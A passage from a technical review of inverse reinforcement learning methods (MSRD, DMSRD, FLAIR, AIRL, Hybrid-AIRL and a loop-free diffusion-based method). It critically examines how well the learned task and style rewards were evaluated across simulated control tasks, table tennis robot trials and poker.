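| Pole, 2020 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.998 | – |
| Hopper, 2020 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.943 | – |
| Pole, 2022 | 10 | about 0.78 | about 0.92 | 0.953 |
| Lunar lander, 2022 | 10 | 0.502 | 0.586 | 0.614 |
| Two-legged walker, 2022 | 10 | 0.281 | 0.401 | 0.582 |

MSRD beat AIRL every time. Its lead was 0.49 in the first experiment, but only 0.05 to 0.14 in the other four.

### The 2020 simulations

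Chen and colleagues trained 20 strategies for the pole and two for the hopper, using bonuses for distinctive behaviour. They added noise to the policies to get test trajectories that ranged from good to bad.

Trajectories that vary in noise are an easy test of a learned reward. In the four-position example, suppose that each test trajectory contains many decisions by one of the two leaners, and that random choices replace some fraction of them. As that fraction rises from 0 to 1, the average task reward falls linearly from −0.77 to −1.5. The average under the reward that AIRL learns from equal amounts of both leaners' data also falls linearly, from 0.31 to −0.78. The correlation between the two averages is therefore 1, even though the learned reward ranks both leans above upright. A high r on such a test set shows that the learned reward falls as behaviour becomes more random, but not that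 it ranks skilled performances correctly.

Another doubt is that Chen and colleagues may have computed r from values rescaled within each strategy, as in their plots. On both leaners' noisy trajectories, with noise levels spread evenly from 0 to 1, this rescaling would raise the correlation of the left-leaner's reward from 0.65 to 1. If they did use rescaled values, 0.998 means that R0 separates good from bad performances within each strategy, but not that it scores all 20 strategies by the same standard. AIRL's 0.51 would also have to come from errors within the strategies, because rescaling removes any constant advantage that one strategy has over another.

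Their formula for AIRL also lacks the shaping term h that Fu and colleagues used to separate the reward from the value function. Without it, AIRL learns an advantage, which assigns the whole penalty for a fall to the action that causes it. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for each step after the pole falls, γ is 0.99 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A fall at step 100 loses 900 points in total, and a fall at step 900 loses 100. The advantage assigns a penalty of about 100 points in both cases, which is the discounted sum of losing 1 point per step forever. If the evaluator sums over the steps without discounting, even a perfectly learned advantage can correlate poorly with the true reward.

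This could explain part of AIRL's low score on the pole. But MSRD's formula also lacks a shaping term, and its reward scored 0.998. Chen and colleagues may have discounted the totals, or their code may have differed from the printed formula. The AIRL formula they printed for their baseline is not the version Fu and colleagues recommended for recovering a reward.

Chen and colleagues also compared the learned strategy rewards on the pole with the true ones, which they knew because they had designed the bonuses. The correlation was 0.779 for MSRD and 0.635 for AIRL. They reported a p-value of 0.043 from a one-tailed t-test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give 0.086, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The evidence that MSRD outperforms AIRL is therefore weaker for recovering individual styles than for recovering the task reward.

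### The repeats in 2022

Jayanthi and colleagues trained ten policies with different styles on the pole and the lunar lander, and Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues added the walker. Both teams tested each reward on 10,000 trajectories recorded throughout the training of such policies. The pole and lander correlations and test statistics for DMSRD and FLAIR are identical in the two papers, so the second paper's only new correlations are for the walker, and it does not independently replicate the first.

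The approximate correlations for the pole are calculated from the results of Fisher's test. Jayanthi and colleagues reported a test value of 58.56 for DMSRD against AIRL and 20.76 against MSRD. Given DMSRD's correlation of 0.953 and 10,000 trajectories for each method, the correlation must be about 0.78 for AIRL and 0.92 for MSRD. With these values, FLAIR leads MSRD by 4% on the pole, 5% on the lander and 45% on the walker. This fits the average lead of 18% over the best baseline that Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues report, most of which comes from the walker.

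On the pole, AIRL did much better in 2022 than in 2020 and MSRD did worse. Several things changed at once:

- There were half as many strategies. With fewer strategies, it is less likely that their preferences will average out, which could hurt MSRD.
- The test trajectories came from partly trained policies. Such policies can fail in systematic ways, which may be harder to score than random noise.
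- Jayanthi and colleagues describe AIRL with its shaping term, which could have helped the baseline.

Nobody has varied these one at a time, so the cause is unknown. The 2022 result probably better indicates how much MSRD adds on a new task, because MSRD's lead there, 0.14, is closer to its leads on the other tasks.

The correlations between learned and true reward on the lander and the walker are low for every method. A correlation of 0.614 means a straight-line fit to the learned reward accounts for 38% of the variation in the true reward, and 0.582 means 34%. An evaluator who used these learned rewards to compare two people would often rank them wrongly.

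Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues attribute this to their test conditions. They turned off the rules that end an episode after a failure, so a failing policy keeps collecting penalties, while success earns only modest rewards. In the four-position example, failures raised the correlation because even a crude reward function could separate them from successes. On the lander, the total penalty also varies widely from one failure to another, so a learned reward function can separate every failure from the successes and still be wrong about the size of each penalty.

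The leads on the pole and the walker are more secure than the lead on the lander. If each saved stage of a policy counts as one sample, as in the previous section's check on the lander, Fisher's test gives 6.6 for DMSRD against MSRD on the pole, 5.4 for FLAIR against MSRD on the walker, and 0.98 on the lander. If each of the ten training runs counts as one sample instead, none of the leads is significant.

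### What produced the better task reward

Jayanthi and colleagues attributed DMSRD's better task reward to the between-class discrimination loss. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues later removed this loss from FLAIR and repeated the pole experiment.

| FLAIR on the pole | Without discrimination loss | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of task reward | 0.954 | 0.953 |
| Average return of policies | −129.6 | −38.5 |
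| Error in recognising strategies | 0.43 | 0.03 |

The error in the last row is the cosine distance between the strategy weights that the rewards imply and the weights FLAIR assigned. The extra loss made the strategies much easier to recognise and improved the policies, but it didn't change the task reward's correlation. FLAIR's lead over MSRD on the pole must therefore come from something else, such as training the strategies one at a time or using fewer of them. FLAIR explained the ten demonstrations with about six strategies, while MSRD had to learn a separate reward for each demonstration.

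Both papers also report a test on 100 demonstrations in sequence. The researchers made 95 of them by mixing the actions of five base policies in random proportions, the same formula the methods use to explain a demonstration. This favours the methods, and it means five strategies are enough to explain all 100 demonstrations. DMSRD found five strategies in one trial on the pole and nine in the other. FLAIR found 17 on the pole, 10 on the lander and 6 on the walker.

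DMSRD's task reward correlation was 0.889 after the 100 demonstrations, compared with 0.953 after ten. Its policies did better, averaging a return of −8.0 compared with −38.5, although the demonstrations were different. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues also saw a small decline in FLAIR's reward correlation, which they attribute to forgetting, because adversarial training keeps changing the reward. A system that keeps learning from new users could therefore get better at the task while its reward becomes less reliable for judging those users.

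### Returns of the trained policies

If a more accurate task reward led to better behaviour, MSRD's policies should have outperformed AIRL's. The table gives the average return under the true task reward in the FLAIR experiments (higher is better).

| Method | Pole | Lunar lander | Two-legged walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, one model per demonstration | −172.7 | −7,418 | −30,637 |
| MSRD | −166.4 | −9,895 | −74,166 |
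| FLAIR | −38.5 | −6,347 | −7,064 |

MSRD earned less reward than AIRL on two of the three tasks and only slightly more on the third, the pole task. The simulator measures the pole's angle in radians, so MSRD's return of −166 over 1,000 steps means the pole was about 9.5 degrees from upright on average, compared with 9.9 degrees for AIRL and 2.2 degrees for FLAIR.

MSRD was no better than AIRL at reproducing the demonstrators' styles either. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues scored the policies with the true style bonuses, and MSRD scored below AIRL on all three tasks. On the walker, MSRD averaged −29.8 and AIRL averaged −5.3.

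These results are compatible with the correlations because the researchers used two different versions of AIRL. They compared policies using a separate AIRL model trained on each demonstration, which suits imitating one person's style. They compared rewards using a single AIRL model trained on all the demonstrations, which suits finding a common task. Each choice gives the baseline a fair chance on that measure, but no AIRL model appears in both comparisons, so the results can't show whether the model with the worse reward also had the better policy.

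MSRD's policies also optimised the combined rewards, not R0, so their returns are only indirect evidence about R0. All the methods had the same number of simulated episodes as FLAIR, which may have been too few for MSRD because it had to train ten policies and eleven reward networks together.

FLAIR's lead is large on the pole and the walker, but the DMSRD and FLAIR papers report different results on the lander. In the DMSRD paper, the new method returned −2,406 and beat the best baseline by 76%. In the FLAIR paper, the return was −6,347 and the lead was 14%. The AIRL baseline's return also changed, from −11,546 to −7,418. The earlier figure may be a copying error, since the same table also lists −11,546.0 as AIRL's log-likelihood on the pole. The FLAIR paper gives that log-likelihood as −29,216.5.

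FLAIR scored highest on this task, but like the other methods, it mostly failed to land the spacecraft. A successful landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, so FLAIR's average is equivalent to more than 60 crash penalties in a 500-step episode.

FLAIR's clearest practical gain was speed. To match a new demonstration equally well, its mixture of existing policies needed 77% fewer episodes than AIRL and 79% fewer than MSRD. These figures exclude three of AIRL's ten policies and four of MSRD's, which never reached the same quality in 10,000 episodes. FLAIR also outperformed InfoGAIL, an earlier method for imitating varied demonstrators, which had a return of −511 on the pole task.

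### Scoring every demonstration under every strategy's reward

Nobody knows a real demonstrator's true reward, so researchers need checks that don't use it. Chen and colleagues scored the demonstrations of every strategy under every strategy-only reward. If the method has separated the styles, topspin strokes should score higher than slices or pushes under the topspin reward. In the pole task, the rewards and demonstrations matched for 16 of the 20 strategies, while guessing would match about one.

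Jayanthi and colleagues repeated the check in 2022. MSRD identified 57% of the strategies on the pole and 83% on the lander, while DMSRD identified all of them on both. The comparison is biased towards DMSRD because its discrimination loss trains the rewards to tell strategies apart on these same demonstrations, and because it had fewer strategies to distinguish. A fairer test would use new recordings from the same demonstrators.

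Cross-scoring cannot show whether the task reward is right. In the four-position example, the true split gives each leaner a bonus on their own side, while the faulty split from the section on MSRD gives each a penalty on the other side. Under either split, each strategy-only reward scores its own demonstrator's favourite lean above the other's. Both splits therefore get a perfect result, even though the faulty one's task reward scores a leaning pole above an upright one.

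For the pole, Chen and colleagues could check the split more directly by plotting the task reward and the strategy-only rewards against the pole's angle. If the task reward peaked away from upright, the plot would show it. This works because the true reward depends only on the angle. A table tennis stroke involves the positions and speeds of several joints and of the ball, and no single plot covers them all.

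### The table tennis trials

Chen and colleagues also ran MSRD on a real robot that learned to return a table tennis ball with a push, a slice and a topspin stroke. To check the task reward, they used it to score recorded trajectories and edited versions of them. The originals averaged 1.476 and the edited versions 1.284.

The difference is in the right direction but hard to interpret. The zero point and scale of a learned reward are arbitrary, so a gap of 0.192 could be large or small. Knowing how much the score varies among good strokes would help. Training also raises the reward for recorded behaviour relative to anything else, so an edit might lower the score just by making the trajectory unusual. A useful control would be an edit that changes the trajectory but still returns the ball. If the score fell just as much, the drop would reflect unfamiliar movements instead of failed strokes.

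The 2022 trial involved more people. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues first recorded one person guiding a robot arm through four strokes: push, slice, topspin and lob. They kept the best of five demonstrations of each and trained a policy on it. They then asked 28 college students to demonstrate their own preferred stroke five times. For each student, the researchers compared three policies:

- the mixture of the four trained policies that came closest to the student's demonstrations, out of 20 mixtures
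- the mixture that was furthest from them
- a new policy trained from scratch on the student's own demonstrations, with 20 practice episodes on the robot

The students returned for a second session and watched the robot play four strokes with each policy, in random order. After each stroke, they answered four questions about how well the robot did the task and six about how well it matched their style.

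| Policy | Task score (16 to 80) | Style score (24 to 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Furthest mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |
| Trained from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |

The students could clearly tell the closest mixture from the furthest one, so the method's measure of similarity matches what people see. The closest mixture also clearly beat the policy trained from scratch on task score. Its lead on style is less certain, because the reported p-value of 0.032 is again one-tailed, and a two-tailed test gives about 0.064.

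Part of the task advantage probably comes from the four base policies, which the researchers had trained carefully on selected demonstrations. Even the furthest mixture, chosen for being unlike the student's stroke, had a slightly higher average task score than the policy trained on that student's demonstrations. Several students called the strokes of the policies trained from scratch "jerky" or "noisy".

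The researchers trained the base policies in this trial by copying the demonstrated actions and then correcting the robot when it drifted from the demonstrated path, so the trial did not test a learned reward. They also tried AIRL on each student's demonstrations, but it produced no meaningful policy within 20 episodes. The ratings are therefore evidence for adapting to a user by mixing policies, but not for splitting a reward into task and style. To test the split, the researchers could have scored the same strokes with R0 and checked whether its ranking agreed with the students' task scores.

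### Training a new policy on the task reward

If a learned reward represents the task, a new policy trained on it should learn the task. Xue and colleagues tested this in their 2025 evaluation of REPRESENT by using SAC to train policies on R0 alone and on the combined rewards. They report a higher correlation with the true task reward and better policies than the baselines, which included MSRD, with improvements of up to 300%.

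The experiments comparing REPRESENT with MSRD used deliberately imperfect demonstrations, produced by stopping the simulated demonstrators' training early. Chen points out in the thesis that demonstrators can differ in skill, environment and body as well as in strategy. MSRD assumes that every demonstrator is nearly optimal, so demonstrations of mixed quality put it at a disadvantage. The results therefore support REPRESENT where both skill and strategy vary, but they do not show that it separates styles better among experts. Each task also had only two strategies, so the experiments don't test whether the differences between many styles average out.

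One task used human demonstrations, in which the experimenters controlled a simulated robot arm by keyboard and moved a kettle to a burner, either by pushing its body or by holding its handle. The true reward at each step was the negative of the kettle's distance from its goal. This design is useful because it combines human habits with a known reward. But because the demonstrators were experimenters following two strategies chosen in advance, the data are tidier than they would be from people who found their own way of doing the task.

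### AIRL in poker

*Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) tested AIRL on recorded human games of two-player poker with fixed bet sizes. The data contain more than a million decisions from strong amateurs and professionals, including a world champion. The researchers learned a reward from these games and used it to train an agent with deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. This agent played against one trained with the same algorithm but with the money won or lost as its reward.

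AIRL's reward was almost useless for teaching poker. The agent trained on it lost by 693 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets. Professionals consider a margin of 50 sizeable. A player who folded every hand would lose about 750, because the two players take turns posting half a big blind and a full one.

The agent trained on Hybrid-AIRL's reward won by 96. Hybrid-AIRL did not use true rewards in poker, so it differed from AIRL in only two ways. An extra loss pushed the policy towards the experts' actions, and random noise changed the policy's actions before they reached the discriminator. This agrees with the Noisy-AIRL finding that the quality of the reward depends on the behaviour given to the discriminator as well as on the demonstrations.

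The poker data came from many players, who presumably had different styles, and neither method included a way to separate them. Mixed styles could have contributed to AIRL's failure, but they can't be the whole explanation, because Hybrid-AIRL learned a usable reward from the same games. The researchers also had to leave out folding decisions, because players who fold never reveal their cards, so neither method could learn directly from examples of when good players fold.

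The same study used MountainCar, a simple task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The state consists only of position and speed, so the researchers could map which action the reward favoured in each state. AIRL's reward strongly favoured pushing right and never favoured coasting. A new agent trained on it never learned to build up momentum. Hybrid-AIRL's reward favoured each of the three actions in some states, and a new agent trained on it reached the goal. The comparison is less even than in poker, because on this task Hybrid-AIRL could also learn from the true rewards of the experts' steps.

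The study also varied the strength of the extra loss on the policy. The setting that produced the best policy during reward learning did not always produce the best reward for training a new agent. An engineer who tunes the method by the policy's performance could therefore choose a worse reward.

### A method that never trains a policy

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the alternation between updating the reward and updating the policy. The method first trains a diffusion model to turn random noise into actions like the demonstrator's. In the maximum-entropy model, the log-probability of an action differs from its soft value Q only by a term that depends only on the state. The diffusion model's estimate of how the log-probability changes with the action is therefore also an estimate of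 how Q changes.

The method recovers the reward in three stages:

1. Fit Q to these slopes, and compute the value V of each state from it.
2. Choose the missing state-dependent term, b(s), which the slopes cannot reveal.
3. Set the reward to Q(s, a) − γV(s′), with b added to both Q and V.

Adding b in this way changes the reward by b(s) − γb(s′), which is reward shaping with −b as the potential. The demonstrations cannot determine b, so the second stage mainly picks a b that keeps the rewards small. States that end the task also constrain b, because their value must be zero.

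Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared nine methods on six tasks by correlating the learned and true rewards of single steps. AIRL ranked fourth with an average of 0.66, and the loop-free method ranked first with 0.77. By rank correlation, AIRL was third with 0.74, behind the loop-free method's 0.85. So on these tasks AIRL still recovers a reward about as well as several much newer methods. Its main disadvantage was that it took longer. On a simulated kitchen task, it took 9.55 hours, while the loop-free method took 1.87 hours, including the time to train the diffusion model.

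They also trained new policies on the loop-free reward in three mazes. The success rates below are for the method's default settings.

| Maze | Step correlation, AIRL | Step correlation, loop-free | Success of new policy, loop-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.65 | 0.83 | 98% |
| Medium | 0.63 | 0.76 | 39% |
| Large | 0.77 | 0.84 | 31% |

The loop-free reward had its highest correlation in the large maze, where the new policy reached the goal least often. Larger mazes are harder to learn under any reward, so the reward may not have caused the low success rate. Still, an engineer can infer little from a single-step correlation of 0.84 about whether a new policy will succeed.

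The results also depend on settings that an engineer would have to choose without knowing the true reward. One is the margin by which Q must rank a demonstrated action above slightly altered ones. In the small maze, the success rate was 98% with a margin of 1, but 57% with a margin of 0.5 and 61% with a margin of 2. The method also needs an assumption about how the demonstrator would act without any reward, and one change to this assumption lowered the return on a swimming task by 27%.

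The loop-free method avoids the problems of training a reward against a changing policy, but it still has the problem of pooled styles. A diffusion model trained on several people's demonstrations learns the mixture of their action probabilities, which is also what AIRL's policy imitates. With equal data from the two leaners, the loop-free method would therefore have the same faulty reward as its target as AIRL does.
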